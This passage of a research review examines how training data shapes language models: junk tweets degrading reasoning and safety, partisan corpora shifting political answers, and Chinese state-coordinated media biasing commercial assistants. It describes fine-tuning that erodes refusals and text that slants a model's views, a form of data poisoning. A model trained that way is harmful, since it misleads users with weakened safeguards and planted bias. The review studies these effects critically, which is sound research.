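Short, popular tweets did the most harm on every measure. As their share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the reasoning score fell from 72.1 to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and finally 57.2. The score on one RULER task, finding the most common words in a long list, fell from 83.7 to 52.3. Mixtures with up to 80% sensational tweets did not harm reasoning, but training entirely on them did.

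Compared with training on the control tweets, training on short, popular tweets lowered reasoning scores by 14.9 points for Llama and by 3.9 to 6.7 points for the three Qwen models. If the type of tweet made no difference, all four models would still score lower one time in sixteen, so the consistency is some evidence of an effect but far from conclusive. On long-context tasks, the gap ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen 3 4B to 20.2 for the smallest model. Llama 3 70B also lost five points on ARC-Challenge after training on the short, popular tweets, but the team reported no version trained on the control tweets.

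### Separating junk from further training

The long, unpopular tweets are an unusual control, because only 1.3% of tweets in the collection are that long. They show the effect of training on the opposite extreme from the junk, but a developer who scraped Twitter would get something much closer to the random sample. The team later added that sample and the C4 web pages, with the same amount of text and the same training.

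Training on random tweets lowered Llama's reasoning score no more than training on web pages did. Both lowered it by over ten points, about half the drop caused by short, popular tweets, so only the other half needs to be explained by the tweets being short and popular. Its long-context score fell by 3.6 points after training on web pages, 17.5 after random tweets and 22.9 after short, popular tweets, which suggests that training on ordinary tweets is enough to cause most of the 22.9-point loss.

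Further training reduced safety regardless of the text used. Even high-quality tweets raised the score for harmful answers from 61.4 to 83.8, almost as much as sensational ones did. A second safety test showed a larger difference between the two, with scores of 61.8 after high-quality tweets and 70.2 after sensational ones. Earlier research had also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken an assistant's refusals.

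The C4 result is also a reason for caution in attributing Yotsuba's lower mathematics score to 4chan posts. Llama's score on a reasoning test fell more after training on clean web pages than Yotsuba's mathematics score did after training on 4chan. The models and tests differ, however, so the two drops are not directly comparable.

The results also depend on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. When Xing and colleagues cut it to a tenth of the usual rate, the junk-trained model's long-context score was 87.6 instead of 71.0, and its gap with the control-trained model shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. The model also learned less from the tweets. At ten times the usual rate, the junk-trained model scored 11.6 and the control-trained model scored 40.3.

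### Popularity, brevity and offensiveness

The engagement definition, which picked out the more harmful tweets, uses length and popularity and ignores content. To test the two factors separately, the team trained Llama on tweets chosen only for length or only for popularity. Reasoning scores were 10.0 points lower after training on short tweets than on long ones, and 16.6 points lower after training on popular tweets than on unpopular ones. Length mattered more on the other tests. Short tweets lowered the long-context score by 16.9 points and raised the score for harmful answers by 28.6, while popular tweets lowered the first by 13.7 and raised the second by 6.4.

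It is easy to see why short texts would make a model worse at handling long ones, but less clear why popular tweets would harm reasoning. The popular tweets were no more repetitive than the control tweets, and their vocabulary was about as varied. Across the whole collection, popularity was only weakly related to length or quality. Perhaps viral posts are often jokes and reactions to events that the text never mentions, which would leave a model with little to learn from them, as with the 4chan threads that lost their images. The team did not test this explanation.

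Offensiveness does not explain the damage well. A toxicity classifier gave the short, popular tweets an average score of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for their control. The sensational tweets scored about the same as the popular ones, at 0.054, but did much less damage to reasoning and long-context performance. All three scores are very low, so the experiment cannot show what a large amount of real abuse would do. The popular tweets were also angrier and considerably more negative than their control, which may have contributed to the damage.

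### Missing reasoning steps

After further training on short, popular tweets, Llama often got science questions wrong because it answered without reasoning. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the errors into types such as a missing plan, a logical flaw or a factual mistake. Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong and gave no reasoning for about 375 of them. After training on tweets chosen only for being short, it got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning for about 120.

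When the team scored the models on the same science questions without asking them to reason, the control-trained model got 46.2% and the junk-trained model got 41.6%. This 4.6-point gap is less than a third of the 14.9-point gap when the models were asked to reason. Much of the "cognitive decline" therefore looks like a habit of replying abruptly, as people do on Twitter, rather than a loss of scientific knowledge, though the habit does not explain the smaller gap that remains.

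Asking the junk-trained model to criticise and revise its own answers made it less likely to skip steps but increased its errors. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds the model skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual mistakes, so some of the improvement came from the stronger model.

### The psychopathy score

In the study, Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on short, popular tweets (the "junk" data). It also rose to 39.7 after training on the control tweets alone, so about half of the increase came from something other than junk. The score did not rise steadily with the share of junk. It was 29.4 with equal parts junk and control, lower than with no junk, and 74.1 at 80% junk.

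None of the Qwen models showed a similar effect. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.5 before further training, 0.3 after training on the control tweets and 1.1 after training on the junk tweets. Qwen 3 4B started at 21.5 and fell to about 2 or below after training on either set. A claim that popular tweets make language models psychopathic would therefore rest on results from one model.

The other traits do not form a clear pattern either. Short, popular tweets raised Llama's narcissism score from the control's 21.9 to 47.0, but also made it more extroverted. Sensational tweets made it more agreeable than high-quality ones did (82.0 against 70.6). In the test, a model chooses between fixed answers, and further training can change how it chooses for reasons unrelated to character. Xing and colleagues defend the test because it uses concrete situations and its results stay consistent when the wording changes.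 That answers the objection that models merely describe themselves, but does not explain why the scores vary so erratically between mixtures.

### How much retraining repaired

Xing and colleagues tried to undo the damage in the junk-trained Llama by training it further on instructions with answers, web pages from C4, or the control tweets. They used up to 50,000 instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. The instructions helped more than the web pages or the control tweets.

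Long-context performance recovered most, with its gap to the untouched model shrinking from 22.9 points to 9. The gap in harmful answers fell from 27.4 to 17.4, but the gap in reasoning fell only from 20.0 to 17.3. The team concludes that the damage is deeply internalised and that this kind of tuning cannot repair it.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because the team compared the repaired model with the untouched one. A fairer comparison would be with a control-trained model given the same extra instructions, since training on the control tweets had itself lowered the reasoning score by five points. The instructions also came from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection with mostly brief answers, which may not suit a model that has stopped showing its reasoning. The team avoided data tailored to the tests because they wanted to measure general recovery. Training on a few thousand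 worked solutions might have restored most of the missing steps, and would have helped show whether the model had lost the ability to reason or had only stopped writing out its steps.

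## Partisan news and forums

A newspaper column that argues for lower taxes can be polite, accurate and well written, so a toxicity filter would leave it in a training corpus. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether such one-sided text changes a model. They trained existing models further on partisan text, gave the models a political questionnaire, and fine-tuned some to detect hate speech and false claims. Most political shifts were small. Average accuracy on hate speech also changed little, but the errors affected different groups.

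### Six corpora and 62 statements

Three of the six corpora came from news outlets and three from Reddit. The team sorted news articles into left, centre and right using ratings from the website AllSides. For Reddit, they used lists of left-leaning and right-leaning communities, and took their "centre" corpus from communities that do not discuss politics. They also used a classifier to remove posts that might be hateful. Removing these posts separated one-sided text from offensive text, which the 4chan experiments could not do.

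Feng and colleagues describe the corpora as similar in size, but the right-leaning Reddit posts were longer. Multiplying the number of posts by their average length gives about 47 million tokens for the right-leaning corpus, 35 million for the left-leaning one and 33 million for the centre.

The researchers trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a Facebook model that fills in missing words) on each corpus. They then gave both models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." The answers produce an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

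RoBERTa received each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement", and the team compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 generated a reply to each statement, and a separate classifier labeled whether the reply agreed with it. Human annotators found a clear position in only 80 of 110 sampled replies. The classifier was correct on 97% of those 80, and the team discarded replies that it labeled with low confidence.

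### How far the models moved

Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The clearest case was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other shifts were small. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, and the news corpora changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. These averages probably let shifts in opposite directions cancel out, because the six-point shift alone would otherwise make the Reddit social average, taken over three shifts, at least 2.

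Training RoBERTa for longer and on larger amounts of partisan text did not make it politically extreme. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed without approaching either end of the scale. The team also compared text from before and after January 20, 2017, when Donald Trump took office. In most cases the later text moved models further from the centre. An exception was right-leaning Reddit, where training on the later posts put RoBERTa further left on economics than training on the earlier ones.

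### Hate speech: similar averages, different errors

The team fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on the same labelled examples of hate speech. The table shows their scores in percent. The first row gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts. The original RoBERTa scored 88.7.

| Target of the text | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
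|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

An overall accuracy $A$ is a weighted average of the accuracies $A_g$ for each group, where $w_g$ is the group's share of the texts:

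$$A = \sum_g w_g A_g$$

The model trained on left-leaning news scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than the one trained on right-leaning news on texts about Black people, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people, but 1.3 points lower on texts about men and 1.8 points lower on texts about Christians. Because such gains and losses can cancel out, the two models differ by only 0.3 points overall, and a company that looked only at the average would treat them as interchangeable.

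Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hatred of minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting hatred of dominant groups. The evidence for the claim about right-leaning models is mixed, since the model trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst of the four on texts about men. Gaps of about one point for a single group may also be partly due to chance.

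The models also made different kinds of errors. According to the paper's appendix, the model trained on right-leaning Reddit caught 87.4% of the hate speech against Black people, and the one trained on left-leaning news caught 84.7%. But about 24% of the texts that the right-leaning model flagged were harmless, compared with 18% for the left-leaning one, so its lower score came from false alarms rather than missed hate speech. With texts about men, the model trained on right-leaning news caught more of the attacks than the one trained on left-leaning news (76.6% against 70.9%), and about 21% of each model's flags were wrong. On a forum, the right-leaning Reddit model would therefore delete more harmless posts about Black people, and the left-leaning news model would leave more attacks on men online.

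### False claims from left and right

For misinformation, the team used claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The averages differed more on this test. Balanced accuracy was 88.8% for the original RoBERTa, 88.6% after left-leaning news and 87.8% after left-leaning Reddit, but 86.5% after right-leaning news and 86.0% after right-leaning Reddit. The team did not test the models trained on centre text, so it is unclear how much accuracy RoBERTa would have lost after further training on news or Reddit posts regardless of their political leaning.

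The models trained on left-leaning text caught more misinformation from right-leaning media but missed more from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, and those trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. For example, the left-leaning models correctly rejected a claim by Trump about record crime but accepted a false one by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, while the right-leaning models did the opposite.

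The scores for single outlets are probably based on few items, though they are given to two decimal places. The model trained on left-leaning news scored 96.30% on the National Review and 82.35% on the Washington Times, both right-leaning outlets. These percentages match 26 out of 27 and 14 out of 17.

### Combining models of different leanings

Feng and colleagues propose combining several partisan models so that one can correct another's errors. The combination reached 90.2% balanced accuracy on hate speech, compared with an average of 88.6% for the single models. On misinformation it reached 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan model.

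Combining models usually helps even if they have no politics. If three models were each right 88% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right 96% of the time:

$$0.88^3 + 3 \times 0.88^2 \times 0.12 \approx 0.96$$

A fair test would compare the partisan group with four models trained on centre text, or on the same text with different random seeds. The team reports no such comparison, so the gain may have little to do with politics. Combining models also takes more computing, and people may still have to settle disagreements.

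They also suggest choosing partisan text to suit a task, for example by training a detector of white supremacist hate speech on text from communities that criticise white supremacy. They are wary of filtering political opinions out of training data, because this could amount to censorship and exclude people from political participation.

### Can a questionnaire measure a model's politics?

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test forced models to pick one of its options. Models gave substantively different answers when free to respond in their own words. Their answers also changed when researchers paraphrased the statements or forced a choice in a different way.

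Feng's team tested four models with seven prompts and six paraphrasing tools and called the results "moderately stable". That may be stable enough to trust a shift of six points, but not one of 0.6. The instability is worse for base models like GPT-2 and RoBERTa. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites evidence that surveys cannot measure a base model's leaning because its answers vary too much with the phrasing of the questions.

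Assistants raise other difficulties. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a survey question as a test. Real users also seldom ask such questions. A model may adapt to the person asking, too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models gave less liberal answers when the prompt identified the user as conservative. Comparisons between languages are harder still because the quiz's official translations may not measure the same thing, as *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

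Tests measure the direction of a model's political lean more reliably than its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by noting that Rozado found the same direction with several other questionnaires. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play instead and scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and the eighth, xAI's Grok, had no statistically significant lean. These results are good evidence that most current assistants lean left, but *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier tests overstated how far.

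### Counting political text in open training data

If language models lean left because of their training data, that data should lean left too. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, checked this for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with public training data. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

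They also had the model GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as more social welfare or tighter limits on migration. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the dataset's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

To measure the models' own stances, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They presented each statement in six versions, paired each version with twelve instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each combination. Averaging the 2,160 answers per statement removes much of the effect of wording. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's stances on the eight policies matched those of the text it was trained on at that stage.

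| Dataset | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 0.93 |

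Every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The post-training data contained less political text, but that text leaned further left. The correlation was already strong in the base versions of Olmo and Falcon, and post-training raised it only slightly. It was not statistically significant for Pythia, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. Ceron and colleagues could follow only Olmo through every stage.

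### Why the correlation does not establish cause

Each correlation rests on eight points, one for each of four left-wing and four right-wing policies. The datasets mostly support the left-wing policies and oppose the right-wing ones, and so do the models. Any two sets of left-leaning views would correlate strongly on these policies, even if one had no influence on the other.

The datasets also resemble each other closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the pretraining corpora. If a model correlates with its own corpus at $r_{12} = 0.92$ and that corpus correlates with another at $r_{23} = 0.96$, the model's correlation with the other corpus cannot be lower than

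$$r_{12}r_{23} - \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)} \approx 0.77$$

Olmo's politics would therefore appear to correlate with those of a corpus it was never trained on. The correlations are what one would expect if training data shaped the models' politics, but they cannot establish that the data is the cause. Ceron and colleagues call them "associative rather than causal".

A model might lean left for reasons other than left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that reward models trained to prefer true statements also preferred left-leaning ones. Reward models score answers during preference training. The truthfulness data had no explicitly political content, and its style did not explain most of the effect, so a model might lean left partly because of how it learned to judge truth. *The Amplifying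 Mirror* (2026) raises the possibility that human raters reward left-leaning answers, although that could not explain a lean in a base model.

### Errors in the classifiers

The two classifiers that sorted documents by leaning found 59% of the left-leaning articles in a test set of news, but 75% of the right-leaning ones. This would make the datasets look less left-leaning than they are. The classifiers also labelled 14% of neutral news articles as partisan, which could bias the results in either direction. They probably make this mistake less often on recipes and product pages, but nearly all web text is neutral, so even a low error rate would produce many false labels. If they wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral pages in Olmo's main corpus as left-leaning, those pages would be about a quarter of all the documents counted as left-leaning.

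The team also found that 80% to 86% of the documents from 94 popular US news outlets came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the corpus. But the team's method classed 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) as left-leaning, so a corpus that drew equally on all of them would have nearly the same share.

The correlation depends on the other classifier, which judged support for policies. Suppose it finds 90% of the documents that support a policy and 70% of those that oppose it. A dataset with equal numbers of both would get a stance of $(0.9-0.7)/(0.9+0.7) = 0.125$ instead of 0. If this error were the same for every policy, it would hardly affect the correlation, but random errors would usually weaken the correlation.

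If the classifier's errors follow party lines, they could make the data and the models seem to agree more than they do. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) found that language models judge political statements differently depending on the party label attached. The classifier might label a document by a progressive politician as supporting every progressive policy it mentions, and the models under study have probably learned the same associations. On the 200 documents used to validate the classifier, its precision ranged from 69% for law and order to 85% for environmental protection. Human labels for a few thousand documents would show whether its errors follow party lines.

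### What post-training adds

Post-training makes models give neutral answers more often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, found that the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma 3, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5. Models may still keep their underlying partisan lean. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training left one model's internal partisan structure intact, although its answers were balanced.

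Post-training can also create preferences. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of base and finished models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and clearer preferences appeared after post-training. They concede that the base models might have preferences that forced choices don't reveal. The study tested preferences between countries rather than between left and right, so its result does not contradict Ceron's.

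Post-training can also make a fact-checking model more likely to doubt particular people. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested models on PolitiFact claims paired with invented profiles of the people who posted them. Of two models post-trained from the same Llama base, only the one that used the open recipe Tülu 3 became more likely to doubt people in lower-status jobs. The effect was below one percentage point, and none of the seven commercial models tested showed it.

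### Experiments with partisan text in 2026

Two recent experiments vary partisan text directly, but both apply it to models that had already been trained. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. These answers were dry and defensible, and named no parties or politicians. After fine-tuning, the model's own answers moved in the same political direction on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, while its score on school arithmetic problems stayed within one point of the original.

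Both fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 had apparently become more willing to go along with a leading question, whichever side it favoured, so not all of the change was ideological. The researchers had GPT-4.1 itself rate how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1, on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views. The model scored 0.11 before fine-tuning, 0.37 after fine-tuning on left-leaning answers and 0.31 after fine-tuning on right-leaning ones.

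In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used a better-matched pair of corpora. They trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on either 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia or the articles on the same subjects from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. The models then debated simulated users with different political outlooks. Users of every outlook argued both sides of each question, so a model could not favour left-leaning users just because it agreed with their position.

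Before this training, the eight-billion-parameter model accepted arguments from left-leaning users 16.2 percentage points more often than from right-leaning users. The gap was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia articles and −1.2 points after training on Grokipedia articles, which is not distinguishable from zero. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 14.3 points to 8.6 after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Since the Wikipedia articles also narrowed the gap, comparing the Grokipedia models only with the originals would overstate the effect of Grokipedia's slant.

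Even training on nonpolitical text can change a model's political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers were far from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and showed no clear political lean.

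None of these experiments included further post-training after the partisan text. No one appears to have varied the share of partisan text in pretraining and then given every model the same post-training. Post-training sometimes reversed the effects of 4chan posts and of stories about misbehaving AI, so a political shift in a base model might also grow, disappear or reverse before the model reaches users.

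## State-coordinated media and answers about governments

In a democracy, a web crawl collects text from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. A government that controls the press can have one account printed thousands of times and suppress the others. A model trained on that country's web text might learn the official account as the normal way to describe that government. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this with six linked studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, May 2026). They conclude that state control of the media already affects the answers of ChatGPT and Claude. They changed a model's training text in one study, and in the other five they looked for signs of the effect in public training data and in commercial models, whose training text is secret.

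They use "state-coordinated media" to mean news that a state has scripted or selected. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack media they oppose. Their Chinese collection has two parts. The larger is about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to scripts from the central government. Both commercial and party newspapers printed these articles. The other is about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

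### Official wording in web text

The team first searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, whose Chinese part has 189 million documents. They counted the five-word sequences in each document and computed the cosine similarity between documents $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of times sequence $k$ occurs in each document. The team counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents that each contain 200 sequences, with no repeats, reach 0.2 if they share 40. Two research assistants checked pairs of documents with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other thought 95% did.

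About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched a state-coordinated article. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, and it was highest for meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the official wording. Most matches were pages that mixed some official wording with other content, rather than reprints. The method does not distinguish pages that repeat the wording approvingly from pages that quote it to criticise it.

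Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia 41 to 1, but this compares copied wording found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for wording copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1, which is a fairer comparison and still large. Ahmed and colleagues found that Common Crawl contained content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media sites, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software.

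### Can commercial models complete the phrases?

The team tested whether commercial models had seen such text by having them complete official phrases from memory. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' endings with the real ones. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of edits needed to correct the ending was less than 40% of the ending's length, so a 20-character ending could have up to seven wrong characters.

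The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a share at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. They had probably seen the official phrases in training, though perhaps on unofficial pages that had copied them. Although official language is formulaic, the models are unlikely to have guessed the endings, because Waight and colleagues estimated that the official phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases. Memorisation does not show that the text changed a model's answers about China.

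### Llama 2 and three kinds of Chinese text

The team ran a controlled experiment with Llama 2 13B, a base model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Its pretraining data contained very little Chinese text, and so almost no Chinese state media. They continued pretraining separate copies on different Chinese texts, with the same amount of training for each. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train every copy, and a comparison model with no added Chinese text, on the same 6,706 requests and answers, nearly all in English.

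The team asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o then judged whether that model's answer or the comparison model's answer was more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, each model's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time.

The table shows how the team chose the texts and how each model answered one of the questions.

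| Text used for continued pretraining | Matched to the scripted articles by | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Length | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted newspaper articles | Topic, year and length | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
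| Scripted newspaper articles | – | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 examples from those articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most 3.3 million tokens. With 144 questions, the sampling error on a figure of 80% is about 6.5 percentage points either way.

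The model trained on general Chinese web pages shows how much of the change comes from further training on Chinese text of any kind. It also became more favourable, and direct copying cannot explain this because the team removed every page that resembled a state-coordinated article. Censorship removes criticism from ordinary Chinese web pages too, so although they serve as a control for scripted text, they do not represent what Chinese people would write without government interference.

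The difference between the general web pages and the unscripted articles is harder to interpret. The unscripted articles come from state-controlled newspapers, but they also contain more news and politics than a random web page, and either factor could have changed the answers.

Comparing scripted with unscripted articles comes closest to isolating the effect of the government's own wording. Both sets came from the same 46 Chinese newspapers, with the same mix of broad topics, years and lengths. The match is imperfect, because a topic could be as broad as "local politics" or "business and finance". Scripted articles may mention Xi or the party more often, which would teach the model more about the subjects of the test. The team also dropped 12.7% of the scripted articles because they found no unscripted match.

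### How robust is the training experiment?

Single answers can be misleading, so the evidence for an effect of scripted news comes from the average over all 144 questions. For example, when asked whether China's local elections are fair and just, the model trained on unscripted newspaper articles gave the most critical answer, citing unfair rules and the need for government approval of candidates. The model trained on general web pages called the elections fair and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system.

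That average shows how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. A model would win 100% of the comparisons even if every answer became only very slightly more favourable. So the team also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as positive about China or not. Training on scripted news raised the share of positive answers, and by more than training on the other two texts. The main result also held with another Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B. The confidence intervals cover variation among questions, but not variation between repeated training runs.

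The effect was strongest when the team asked questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. English answers also became more favourable, but by less. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China, which suggests that the training did not simply make answers more favourable in general.

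In one variant, the team translated the fine-tuning data into Chinese. This weakened the effect of all three kinds of text, even though the data consisted of general instructions not meant to correct the model's politics. A commercial assistant receives far more post-training than these models did, some of it presumably in Chinese, so the same articles might affect it less.

The articles were also the last Chinese text the models were trained on, and more recent training text tends to have more influence, as it did in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. Waight's team advise caution about their own result for this reason in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), an article for the political science site Good Authority. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how much it shifts them when mixed into trillions of tokens of other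 text.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team publicly registered a plan to test this prediction, then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language the prompts were in. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time.

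For 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. The results varied by question, with the Chinese prompt producing clearly more favourable answers to some and clearly less favourable answers to others.

The team then repeated the test on a larger scale, with 828 questions about six countries and language models as judges. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable one this often:

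| Model | Share of comparisons (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 |

Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude Opus judged the Anthropic ones, so a judge's bias could have affected the figures. Waight and colleagues corrected for such errors with a sample of human labels and got similar results.

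### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions, such as whether a leader is a dictator, may not resemble what people ask. The team therefore took 822 Chinese prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, every model they tested answered more favourably in Chinese.

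The researchers also examined how WildChat users bring up Chinese politics. Of 98 such conversations, 46 began with a request to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 29 with a request for information or an opinion. A slant in the model could therefore pass into documents that other people read, with no sign that a language model wrote them. But they estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics.

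### Thirty-seven countries

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The team chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live, so web text in that language should mostly reflect one country's media. They put about 134 questions on each country to four commercial models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

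The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom. It also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

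This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. The six with the freest press are all Nordic or Baltic, while the ten with the least free press are all wholly or partly in Asia, including four in Central Asia. The two groups also differ in wealth and in how much text they publish online. The team excluded languages that GPT-4o translated badly, but a model may still write blander answers in Turkmen than in Swedish.

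The measure also includes questions about opposition figures. In most countries, these make up half of the questions about leaders, or about one question in eight overall. Praise for an opposition leader is hardly a sign of state influence. The team report that the pattern holds when they analyse the types of question separately, so including opposition figures probably weakens the measure without explaining the result.

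### Repeating the audits on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had essentially retired the models it tested by the time it appeared. So the team repeated the audits on newer models and put the results on their project website. In *Model Audit*, they tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, with a panel of six language models as judges. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

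The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose Chinese answer won only 59% of the comparisons. But its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, so there was little room for its Chinese answers to be more favourable. Comparing languages within one model cannot detect a slant that is the same in both.

In *Cross-Model Audit*, the team solved this problem by also comparing different models in the same language. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a strength $s_i$ and estimates the strengths from the results of all the comparisons:

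$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

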